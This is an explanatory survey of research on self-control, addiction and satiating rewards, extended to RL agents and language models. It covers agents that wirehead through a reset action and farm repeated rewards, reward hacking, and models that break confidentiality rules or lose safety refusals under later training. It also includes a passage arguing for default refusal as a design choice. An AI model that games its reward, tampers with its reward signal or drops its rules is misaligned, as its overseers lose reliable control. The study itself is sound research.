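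Precommitment doesn't depend on this belief. An agent that expects its preferences to reverse can remove the tempting option or penalize it in advance. In the example, an immediate fine of just over 3 for eating the treat would make the agent exercise even at the last moment. Three days ahead, the agent would give up as much as 0.21 to put the fine in place. People do this when they put savings where they can't easily reach them or sign a contract that costs them money if they fail.

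### Learning about one's own self-control

Precommitment also takes away flexibility. Someone locked into exercising has to do it even when ill. Whether precommitment is worthwhile depends on how well they would resist temptation without it, which they may not know. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, models how a person might find out. A far-sighted Planner decides whether to commit, and a short-sighted Doer chooses if the Planner does not.

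Suppose a session of exercise has a long-run benefit of 0.7 and an immediate cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 on a given day. Ideally, the person would exercise whenever the cost was below 0.7. A Doer with self-control θ exercises only if the cost is below 0.7θ. The Planner can see whether the Doer exercised but not what the cost was.

| | Chance of exercising | Average payoff |
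|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 100% | 0.200 |
| Free choice, strong Doer (θ = 0.9) | 63% | 0.243 |
| Free choice, weak Doer (θ = 0.2) | 14% | 0.088 |

The Planner should leave a strong Doer free and commit a weak one. If the Planner considers only the next session, it should leave the Doer free when the probability that the Doer is strong is above about 72%. Suppose the Planner starts at 90%. One missed session lowers this to about 79% and a second lowers it to 62%, so the Planner commits the Doer. But a strong Doer will miss the first two sessions 14% of the time because both fall on difficult days. A committed Doer always exercises, so the Planner gets no further evidence that could show the commitment was unnecessary. Similarly, the Q-learning agent that stops trying exercise after one bad session gets no further evidence about exercise.

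A Planner who values learning will experiment for longer, but Ali shows that anyone short of perfectly patient may still stop too early and end up with needlessly strict rules. Overconfidence can't last forever in this model, because an overconfident Planner leaves the Doer free and eventually learns the truth from the Doer's lapses.

This seems at odds with how often people overestimate their self-control. But Ali's result is about the very long run, and people may start out optimistic and learn slowly, especially if they are also learning what the activity is worth. The model also assumes that people interpret their lapses correctly, which the gambler with the unlucky machine doesn't do.

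Partial commitments, such as a fine that the person can choose to pay, still allow some lapses and so some learning. Ali works out when a range of partial commitments is rich enough for people to learn the truth about themselves. His standard model of saving meets the condition, because people can lock away part of their money and still see how they spend the rest.

### Innate responses that override learned value

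An animal may know which action brings the most reward and still do something else. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) attributes this to innate responses, such as approaching anything that predicts food. These responses are usually useful, but an animal can't easily drop them when they stop working.

Pigeons provide the clearest case. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start to peck it, although the food comes whether they peck or not. In a 1969 experiment, David and Harriet Williams withheld the food whenever a pigeon pecked. The birds pecked less often but did not stop, so they lost food.

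Dayan and colleagues add the innate response to an ordinary learner. Let q_N be the learned value of not pecking, q_G the learned value of pecking, and v the average reward the bird has come to expect when the key lights up. The probability of not pecking is

p = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q_N − q_G) − ωv]),

where σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving one half, and μ sets how strongly the bird favours the better-rated action. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the innate response. With enough experience, q_N approaches 1 and q_G approaches 0, so the bird's estimates are correct. With μ at 5, the bird gets the food about 99% of the time if ω is 0, 95% if ω is 0.2 and only 38% if ω is 0.8.

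In this model, learning strengthens the harmful response. A bird that holds back gets more food, so it expects more from the lit key, which makes it more eager to peck. Dayan and colleagues also cite animals that mastered dropping an object into a chute for food, but later became unable to let go of it when an innate response took over.

In another experiment they cite, Wayne Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a "looking-glass" world, where they had to run away from food to get to it. The chicks never learned to and kept running towards the food. This fits an innate urge to approach, but a chick that hardly ever runs away also has little chance to discover that running away works. The pigeons are better evidence because they often held back and got food when they did.

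Dayan and colleagues suggest that some apparent impatience in people has the same origin. A person on the way to work may go into a bakery because the smell of cake draws them in, even if they value the future as much as ever. They don't think this can explain all hyperbolic discounting, because people also discount steeply in abstract choices where there is nothing to approach. In their account, willpower means lowering ω, and hiding the cake should help by removing the cue. They acknowledge that many details of the model, including how ω is set, had little data behind them.

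### A drug in the game of Snake

An artificial agent can also learn to pursue a large immediate reward at the expense of its total score. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained Q-learning agents to play Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid eating seeds. The snake grows by one cell with each seed and dies if it hits a wall or its own body. The researchers added a "drug" that gave k times the reward of a seed but made the snake u cells longer, making survival harder. Long-run success here is the total reward in a game.

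They count behaviour as addictive if the agent prefers the drug even though it leaves the snake in a worse position. Let the reward for a seed be 1, and let V be the value of the position after eating a seed instead of the drug. The drug adds k − 1 immediately, and the most it can cost later is γV. On an n × n grid, a snake of starting length L₀ has room to eat at most n² − L₀ seeds, so V can't be higher than that. The agent is therefore certain to prefer the drug if

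(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀.

Behzadan and colleagues also require k to be less than u, so that the drug gives less reward per cell of growth than seeds do.

The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid, a starting length of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. In one experiment, the drug gave 1.5 times the reward of a seed and added 4 cells to the agent's length. In another, it gave 6 times the reward and added 8 cells. Agents in both experiments had lower total scores than agents that got neither reward nor growth from the drug. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant.

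The paper says that the second drug meets both conditions, but its value of (k − 1)/γ is only 5.6, below the required 60. A drug that met both would need k above 55 and u higher still, so a single dose would almost fill the grid. The first condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a weaker drug could still lead to addictive behaviour. The lower scores don't show that this happened, since growing by 4 or 8 cells at a time would make the game harder even for a snake with no special preference for the drug. Behzadan and colleagues themselves suggest that the agents had settled on a mediocre strategy and that more exploration could fix this.

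The experiment was inspired by Redish's 2004 model but leaves out D, the fixed surprise that learning can't cancel. The drug in Snake is just a larger reward, and with enough experience the agent's estimate of it would stop rising. The experiment is therefore an early demonstration of how a badly chosen reward can hurt performance, but it doesn't yet test whether artificial agents can become addicted in Redish's sense. A better test would add D to one group of agents, give another group an equally large ordinary reward, and see whether only the first group kept choosing the drug after long training.

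## Artificial agents with rewards that satiate

The drug in Snake always gave the same reward, however much of it the snake had already eaten. An artificial agent might be safer if its rewards satiated, because it would gain nothing by pursuing any of them without limit. In this section, long-run success means how well the agent does the task its designer set.

### The case for a reward with a limit

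*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that goals with an upper limit reduce the incentive for extreme actions. In the standard example of an extreme action, an imaginary machine called the paperclip maximiser turns the whole world into paperclips because each one adds to its reward. Suppose the machine instead aims for 100 paperclips, and its drive is the square of the difference between its paperclip count and 100. The 100th paperclip lowers the drive from 1 to 0 and the 101st would raise it to 1 again, so the machine should stop at 100.

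Pihlakas also wants agents to have several needs, so that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, an agent might be 4 units short of both food and water but have time to collect only 4 units in total. If it gets the same reward for every unit, it has no reason to divide its time between food and water. If its drive is the sum of the squared shortages, collecting only food leaves a drive of 16, while collecting 2 units of each leaves 8.

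A limit on reward doesn't remove every reason to go too far. A machine that is 99% sure it has made 100 paperclips could still gain by counting them again, but the possible gain is so small that a small penalty for further effort might be enough to stop it.

Satiation also doesn't make an agent share. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. At each step, that agent either ate or passed food to its partner. It hardly ever shared when its reward depended only on its own drive, even if it could see that its partner was hungry. It learned to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. Hunger raises an agent's drive by about 2.94 in their model, so feeding a hungry partner then lowers the first agent's drive by half that amount, 1.47. Skipping a meal when well fed raises it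 by only 0.29 on average.

### Limits based on opponent processes

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate limit for each behaviour. It starts from Solomon and Corbit's opponent process theory in psychology, in which a short pleasure leads to a weaker but longer unpleasant after-effect. If someone repeats the behaviour before the after-effect has faded, the after-effects add up. A behaviour that is good for people when occasional can therefore be bad for them when frequent.

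Under this proposal, an AI system would have a database describing the pleasure and after-effect of behaviours. Before acting, it would look up similar behaviours and calculate how often it could repeat the action before the total effect became harmful. If it found nothing similar, it would ask a person. In one simulation, an office needs a batch of five paperclips. The total benefit is highest at five, and the safe limit is about 12.

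However, Henry and colleagues chose the strength of the after-effect so that the benefit would peak at 5. The example shows that their equations can represent a sensible limit, but not that a machine could find one. They also didn't train an agent to use the limit. Some settings of the equations produce no limit, so a designer would have to rule those out. The system might also copy a limit from one behaviour to another that looks similar but has different effects. Even with correct limits, it could move from one excess to another, just as a person who has had enough cake may still want crisps.

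### Tests of agents with limited needs

Pihlakas tested several kinds of agent in a small grid world. In one version of the world, agents scored points for eating and could never eat too much. In others, they lost points if their level of food, or of food and water, was too low or too high. One kind of agent, DQN, uses a form of Q-learning that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. PPO, another common method, directly adjusts how likely the agent is to take each action. The table gives the average score for the best version of each kind of agent.

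| Agent | Food without a limit | Food with a limit | Food and water with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a language model | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

An agent following the handwritten rules can meet these needs. DQN did almost perfectly when more food was always better, but no better than chance once there was a limit to how much food was good for it. Pihlakas tested it after about a million training steps, on layouts it had not seen. When the layout stayed the same, its best score with the limit rose only to −72.91. We can't tell from the totals whether the agents ate too much or too little. The language model's scores are also weak evidence because they come from a single run of each test.

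*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid to test whether language models could manage such needs without having to move around. At each step, the model read its current levels and rewards, then replied with how much to consume. Random changes also raised or lowered the levels. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten 100-step runs of every test.

Both models mostly kept a single need close to its target. With two needs, they sometimes let one run far past its target while managing the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, and by step 99 that need was 10,984 units above its target. The model had just consumed 325 units for a reward of 325, while the penalty at that level was 109,840.

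Another test had no upper limit, but each extra unit brought a smaller reward. The models had to divide 10 units per step between two goals, whose totals started at 110 and 120. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon gave everything to the first goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the paper's formula, this earned a reward of about 254, even before a penalty for imbalance, while totals of 615 each would have earned 337.

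Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or defaulted to maximising. They didn't test these explanations and don't report how often each failure occurred. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. The models only read their rewards as text rather than being trained on them, so the experiment tests whether they can follow instructions about limits over many steps. It doesn't test what they would learn if trained with satiating rewards.

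### A satiating reward with a reset action

An agent trained on a satiating reward may be able to satisfy its needs without doing the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested this by giving agents an action that reset their needs.

The agents had to solve puzzles on small grids, seeing only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of them. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. An agent that finishes on step t of a maximum T gets a task reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, and one that fails gets 0.

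Each agent also had three needs, which started at 0.5 and grew a little on every step, up to a maximum of 1.

| Need | What relieves it | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | A view the agent hasn't yet had in this episode | 0.1 |
| Grasp | Picking up an object (only a key in KeyCorridor) | All of it |
| Open | Opening or closing a door in DoorKey, or opening the locked door in KeyCorridor | All of it |

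An agent's drive was the sum of its squared needs, and its satiation reward on each step was the amount by which its drive fell. The reset action set all three needs to 0 but made no progress on the puzzle. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

### Why solving the puzzle still pays more

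As in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, the satiation rewards in an episode add up to the starting drive minus a weighted sum of the later drives. The weights and drives are never negative, so the total can't be more than the starting drive, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reset action doesn't change this limit, because it only sets the next drive to 0. An agent that uses it on the first step gets the whole 0.75. If its needs then grow by 1/160 per step, its drive is about 0.012 ten steps later. A second reset would only give back the 0.012 the agent lost while its needs were growing.

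An agent that never solves the puzzle therefore gets a reward of at most 0.75 per episode. A typical DoorKey layout takes at least 17 steps to solve. If the agent resets its needs once and then takes the shortest route, the task reward is about 0.97, or 0.82 after discounting at 0.99 per step. The reward from the reset brings the total above 1.5.

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle after the experiments. At the growth rates used with the reset action, an agent that could see the whole grid could always earn at least 1.462 by solving the puzzle. The trained agents could not see the whole grid.

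In a simplified version of DoorKey, the best plan was to use the reset once or twice and still go to the goal. The reset added only 0.012 to the total reward at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. Picking up the key and opening the door would have relieved the agent's needs anyway.

### What the agents learned

PPO usually rescales its estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action was, so that the estimates have a similar spread in every batch of experience. Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without this rescaling. Each entry below is the number of runs solved out of 20.

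| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | With reset | Without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 | 20 |

In DoorKey, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. The bound on the satiation reward kept the right behaviour optimal, but PPO rarely found it when the reset action was available.

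The failing agents' choices were close to random, so they hadn't simply learned to use the reset all the time. In DoorKey with rescaling, they used it on about 6% of steps at the slower growth rate and 27% at the faster one, compared with 14% if they had chosen at random among the seven actions. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. In a later test, they collected 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward but less than half of the total reward available from solving the puzzle.

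In DoorKey with rescaling, the satiation reward helped. Agents that received only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs, and adding satiation at the slower growth rate raised this to 20. Also adding the reset action, which let agents satisfy their own needs, reduced it to 1, fewer than with the task reward alone. Without rescaling, agents with only the task reward solved no runs, so the reset could not lower the result below that baseline.

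Metoyer suggests that even a random agent uses the reset often enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the satiation reward. Each use also gives an immediate reward, while a random agent rarely reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards may affect learning more than the rare large one. This explanation is untested, but it fits the training records. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, but in most runs it never learned to go back. Like the Q-learning agent that gives up on exercise after one session, these agents had tried the better activity but not learned its value.

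The failure might depend on how PPO is set up. Nearly every run used the same settings apart from rescaling. These included a small bonus for varied actions, and changing it could matter a lot because the failing agents acted almost at random. The study is also a single-author preprint about two small puzzles and one learning method, so it is too early to say how common the problem is.

### Charging for the reset

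Penalizing each use of the reset can return the agent to the task. Metoyer tested several penalty sizes in DoorKey at the slower growth rate, with rescaling.

| Cost per reset | Runs solved out of 20 | Share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

A random agent would use the reset about 91 times in a full episode. With a penalty of 0.1 per use, it would lose about 9.1 in reward to gain at most 0.75 from satiation, so it would have a strong reason to stop. Agents learned the puzzle more slowly with this penalty than without a reset action, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still used the reset at least once per episode. Metoyer didn't test any penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

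A designer can penalize an agent for using the reset only if they know the reset exists and can detect its use. In these experiments the reset was a labelled action, but a real system might have ways to affect its reward that nobody has noticed.

### Whether satiation helps exploration

The agents with satiation but no reset might have done well because growing needs pushed them to explore. Metoyer tested this by keeping only the need to explore. These agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew by 1/640 per step and in none when it grew by 1/160. Agents with a standard bonus for views they had seen less often in the episode solved it in 17 of 20 runs.

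Needs that grew back also didn't speed up learning. With all three needs growing by 1/160 per step, the typical agent first solved DoorKey after about 312,000 steps of training, compared with 283,000 when the needs didn't grow. The advantage seems to have come from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which worked as hints because the designer had chosen events that lead to the goal.

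### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments. From the third round on, Metoyer also recorded a digital fingerprint of each prediction file, which would reveal later changes. But the dates are self-reported, so readers can't confirm the predictions came before the results. The 94 predictions and tests are grouped into 23 hypotheses, of which 14 were supported and 9 were not. Several of the unsupported hypotheses concern "farming", where an agent repeats an action in the world, such as dropping and picking up the key, to collect the same reward again.

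| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula based on need growth, discount factor and reward size predicts farming | Changing the discount factor or reward size did not have the predicted effect |
| Agents paid only once for each event don't farm | The measure labelled all 10 runs as farming, although replays showed agents prolonging episodes instead |
| Agents farm because they get stuck before finding the goal | Starting them near the goal early in training left 10 of 20 runs farming, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise |
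| Larger satiation rewards cause more farming unless PPO rescales its estimates | No agents farmed without rescaling, whatever the reward size |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | They did not |
| Rescaling makes heavy use of the reset more common | Every run passed the threshold for heavy use, with or without rescaling |
| At a cost of 0.1, agents keep using the reset and fail | All 20 runs solved the puzzle |
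| Farming also occurs in KeyCorridor | It appeared early in training but didn't last |
| Many agents partly learn to reach the goal and then get worse | Only 7 of 77 runs that found and lost the goal did so |

The failed prediction about cost is encouraging, because Metoyer had expected only about 3 of the 20 runs to succeed. The last failure changed the explanation of the main result. The reset had mostly kept agents from learning the task, rather than drawing them away from something they already knew.

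### Reward tampering and farming

Using the reset is reward tampering, also called wireheading, because it changes the needs that the reward is calculated from. Farming does not tamper with the reward signal, since an agent that keeps dropping and picking up the key really does pick it up each time. The agent in Snake likewise collected the drug in its world.

Farming was common in DoorKey even without the reset action, as long as PPO rescaled its estimates and the needs grew quickly. No agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming was a bad strategy because picking up the key relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum. Agents that farmed at the fastest growth rate, 1/20, ended up with a satiation reward between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

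A reward without a limit can make farming worthwhile. When Metoyer replaced satiation with a fixed bonus for every event, including repeats, agents farmed in all 20 runs. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and collected a total bonus of about 77, far more than they could get by solving the puzzle. Their reward encouraged this behavior, which is a form of the reward hacking also found in language models. In contrast, the agents that farmed a satiating reward were making a mistake, because they would have received more reward by solving the puzzle.

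The two problems need different remedies. Penalizing the reset wouldn't stop an agent from farming the key, because farming doesn't use the reset. Rewarding each event only once removes the incentive to repeat it. In a later test with this rule, agents in all 20 runs solved DoorKey without farming. But the rule wouldn't protect a reward signal that the agent could change directly.

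## Whether learned values survive further training

Most of Metoyer's failing agents had never learned to solve the puzzle. An agent can also learn what people want and lose it later, when further training rewards something else. A company might teach an AI assistant not to share confidential documents, then train it further with an automatic scorer that checks only whether it finished the job. Whenever finishing the job requires sharing a confidential document, the scorer rewards the assistant for breaking the rule.

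In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study how long learned values last under further training. In every situation in their model, the agent can take a task action, which completes the job, or a conduct action, which follows the rule. Long-run success means choosing between them as people would want. They measure it by how fast copies of the agent multiply when people's rewards decide which copies to keep.

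### Copies that share the same outcome

Brennan and colleagues call a population of copies a lineage. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and each chooses between two actions. The environment then rewards one of the actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the rest leave none.

Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. If a share f of the lineage takes the task action, the lineage grows by a factor of mf in a task generation and m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors,

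log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.8. The table takes m to be 2.

| Share taking the task action | Chance that a given copy gets a reward | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out in the first conduct generation |

A single copy does best by always taking the task action, but if every copy does this, the lineage lasts only five generations on average. If copies instead match the 80–20 split, each is rewarded only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the lineage grows fastest because some copies survive every outcome. As with evolved rewards, selection favours a different behaviour from the one that looks best for an individual.

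This result depends heavily on all copies sharing the same outcome. If each copy had its own user, judging independently, the lineage would grow fastest by always taking the task action. If the copies shared an outcome in only half of the generations, the best share of task actions would be 88%. The 80–20 split also isn't a prediction about today's assistants, because ordinary training adjusts one set of weights rather than breeding a population of copies. The results about how long a lesson lasts don't depend on the split, because they follow from how the agent learns.

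### Three ways to choose between task and conduct

Brennan and colleagues compare three policies, the simplest of which always takes the task action. Sandboxes, their term for environments that reward only finished tasks, favour this policy over every other, so a good score in a sandbox gives no information about conduct.

Another policy weighs the two objectives with fixed weights. If u_T is how much finishing the task is worth and u_C is how much the rule matters, the agent takes the task action with probability

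σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C),

where σ again turns a number into a probability. Brennan and colleagues tested this in an invented environment with 144 situations. People never rewarded the task action in the 60 situations where u_C was 2 or more. The best weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With these weights and a u_C of 2.5, the agent breaks the rule 0.5% of the time when the task is worth 1, 29% of the time when it is worth 3, and over 99% of the time when it is worth 6. A valuable enough task can therefore buy a violation. Setting the task weight to 0 would prevent this, but the agent would then take the conduct action at least half of the time everywhere, even where people nearly always want the job done.

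The third policy learns by counting. If a situation has come up n times and the environment rewarded the task action on k of them, the agent takes the task action with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n).

Here α and β work like imaginary earlier experiences. Setting both to 1 gives a uniform prior, so the agent starts out treating every reward frequency as equally likely. If each reward is worth 1 and nothing follows it, this fraction is also the agent's learned value for the task action. The fraction doesn't include the value of finishing the task, so increasing that value can't lead the agent to commit a violation.

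After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, the learned policy's growth rate was 0.005 below the best possible, compared with 0.074 below for the fixed-weight policy, even though nobody had specified which rules had exceptions. But in 20 of the 60 situations where people never rewarded the task action, the learned policy broke the rule more often than the fixed-weight policy did, because its probability of breaking the rule falls with experience but never reaches 0.

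### How long a reversal takes

Suppose an agent with a uniform prior has seen people reward conduct 80 times and the task 20 times in one situation. It takes the task action with probability 21/102, or about 21%. The agent then enters a sandbox, where every exposure rewards the task. After n exposures, the probability is

(21 + n) / (102 + n),

which reaches one half when n is 60. If the agent had ten times the experience, with 800 rewards for conduct and 200 for the task, the probability would be (201 + n)/(1002 + n), and reaching even odds would take 600 exposures.

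| Sandbox exposures | Chance of the task action after 100 earlier experiences | Chance after 1,000 earlier experiences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| 30 | 38.6% | 22.4% |
| 60 | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| 200 | 73.2% | 33.4% |
| 600 | 88.5% | 50.0% |

So more experience makes the lesson proportionally harder to reverse. But the agent's conduct gets worse well before it reaches even odds. Over its first 60 sandbox exposures, the less experienced agent would take the task action about 22 times on average, compared with about 12 if the sandbox had not changed it.

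When people have rewarded conduct every time, every task action breaks the rule, so early violations are easier to define. For this case, Brennan and colleagues calculate how many sandbox exposures bring the agent to even odds, and after how many it has probably broken the rule at least once.

| Earlier rewards for conduct | Exposures to even odds | Exposures by which a first violation is more likely than not |
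|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

An agent with N earlier rewards for conduct typically first breaks the rule after about √(2N ln 2) exposures, so 100 times as many rewards delay the first violation only about tenfold. The first violation comes sooner when there are many copies of the agent. If 100 copies each make their own choice at every exposure, then even after 1,000 rewards for conduct, at least one will probably have broken the rule by the fourth exposure.

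A bad lesson is just as hard to remove. An agent that starts with 100 sandbox exposures needs 100 rewards for conduct before it is again as likely to follow the rule as to break it, and after 1,000 rewards it still breaks the rule about 9% of the time.

### Agents that forget

The counting agent gives every experience the same weight, however old it is. An agent with finite memory instead moves its probability of breaking the rule a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, as the reference level does in habituation. If the fraction is 0.1 and the agent never breaks the rule before entering the sandbox, its probability of breaking it after seven exposures is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. This is the same whether it had earlier received a thousand rewards for conduct or a million.

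Forgetting also helps an agent adapt faster when people change their minds. If they do so after rewarding conduct 1,000 times, the counting agent needs another 1,000 experiences to reach even odds, while the forgetful one needs seven. But neither agent can tell such a change from a scorer that ignores conduct, because in both cases it sees only rewards for the task. The forgetful agent therefore keeps its good conduct only while people keep rewarding it.

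### Rules that experience cannot change

A designer could also build in a prohibition, which makes the task action unavailable in some situations regardless of what the agent experiences. Brennan and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of a strong prior. The table compares the prohibition with a uniform prior and with a prior that adds 10,000 imaginary rewards for conduct, over 139 exposures to one situation.

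| Starting point | Expected violations per copy if people never reward the task | Chance that 100 copies commit no violation in that case | Chance that 100 copies survive if people reward the task 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 4.5 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong prior | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

If a single violation would lead a regulator to shut down the whole deployment, only the prohibition is safe. But if the designer is wrong and people occasionally want the task done, the prohibition wipes out the lineage the first time they want it, which happens after 20 exposures on average. The strong prior does almost as badly, because probably none of the 100 copies will take the task action when people want it.

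The last column probably exaggerates the harm from a mistaken rule. It assumes that an agent leaves no copies after refusing a job that people wanted done, but customers might put up with an occasional needless refusal. In an appendix, Brennan and colleagues let such an agent leave half as many copies as one that did the job. Always refusing is then best unless people reward the task more than half of the time. An agent that knew this could refuse by default and change its behaviour if its estimate of how often people reward the task passed one half. After 100 rewards for conduct, it would commit no violations in its first 100 sandbox exposures, while the ordinary counting agent would probably have committed one by the twelfth. This approach looks better than a permanent ban when the designer might be mistaken and a violation wouldn't be catastrophic.

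### Small networks with and without replay

Real AI systems don't keep a separate count for each situation, so Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, in the same 144 situations. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others learned to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also trained on random samples of all their past observations (replay). After 20,000 generations with human rewards, all the networks spent 3,000 generations in a sandbox, or about 21 exposures per situation.

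| Learner | Chance of breaking a rule after the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Counting agent | 13% |
| Predicts rewards, with replay | 12% |
| Predicts rewards, without replay | Over 99% |
| Repeats its rewarded actions, with replay | At most 0.01% |
| Repeats its rewarded actions, without replay | 100% |

The predicting networks with replay also became harder to reverse as they gained experience, roughly in line with the model. After 14, 139 and 1,389 human exposures per situation, they needed 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox exposures, respectively, to reach even odds. Without replay, one sandbox exposure per situation was enough at all three levels of experience.

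The benefit of replay is partly built into the design, because a network that keeps training on its old examples is never trained only on the sandbox's task rewards. The most resistant network always took whichever action had earned more rewards, instead of choosing actions in proportion to how often they were rewarded. It therefore kept the strict rules but did not make the exceptions that people sometimes wanted.

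### Goals that matched only in training

The networks with replay, which repeated their rewarded actions, never broke the strict rules on tasks worth up to 3, the highest value they had met in training. When Brennan and colleagues raised the value to 6, before any sandbox training, the networks with replay broke the rule 69% of the time and those without it 83%. The networks had learned something that agreed with the rule only in the situations they had seen, and no later training had reversed it.

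Researchers had described a similar problem several years earlier. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formally defined and named it. The agent still acts competently in a new environment, but it pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level might learn to run to the right. If somebody moves the coin, the agent runs skilfully past it. The paper found such failures in agents trained on Procgen, a set of computer games with randomly generated levels, and found that more varied training could reduce them.

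An agent that only bumped into walls in the new level would have lost competence, which is a different problem from having the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates the two because their remedies differ. A better model of the world helps an agent find its way, but if the agent's goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more effectively.

Varied training levels may not be enough if few of them distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs right still collects it in the other 99%, so its average reward is only slightly below the best possible and training does little to change its behavior. But in the 1%, it misses the whole reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies methods that concentrate training on the levels where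 an agent falls furthest short of the best it could do. In grid worlds, agents trained with these methods pursued the wrong goal less than agents trained on ordinary random levels. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall, which the methods did not always find.

### Later training of language models

Developers train a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of examples, partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. Further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems sometimes weakens these refusals. This would not happen in the counting model, where experience in one situation leaves the agent's choices in all others unchanged. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the weakening is a structural property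 of fine-tuning and not only a result of bad data. According to *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), it happens faster when the new examples resemble the ones used for safety training.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how training on harmless examples can damage a model's safety. At first, the new task changes the model in directions almost at right angles to those that matter for safety, so the changes seem safe. As training continues, its path can curve towards the safety directions. Under the theory's conditions, early damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a safety check after a short run could greatly underestimate the damage from a longer one.

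*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also supports the prediction about memory. It fine-tuned three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, using several methods designed to stop networks from forgetting. These methods preserved safety whether or not the data included harmful examples. DER, which replays stored examples, gave the best balance of safety and usefulness, but methods that instead limit changes to the model also helped.

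An earlier lesson may also survive because nothing has challenged it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during training. The models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The models first learned to imitate example answers. In one Llama model, this raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 when the examples came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but by only 0.01 when they came from Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Most of the WildChat change came in the first tenth of training.

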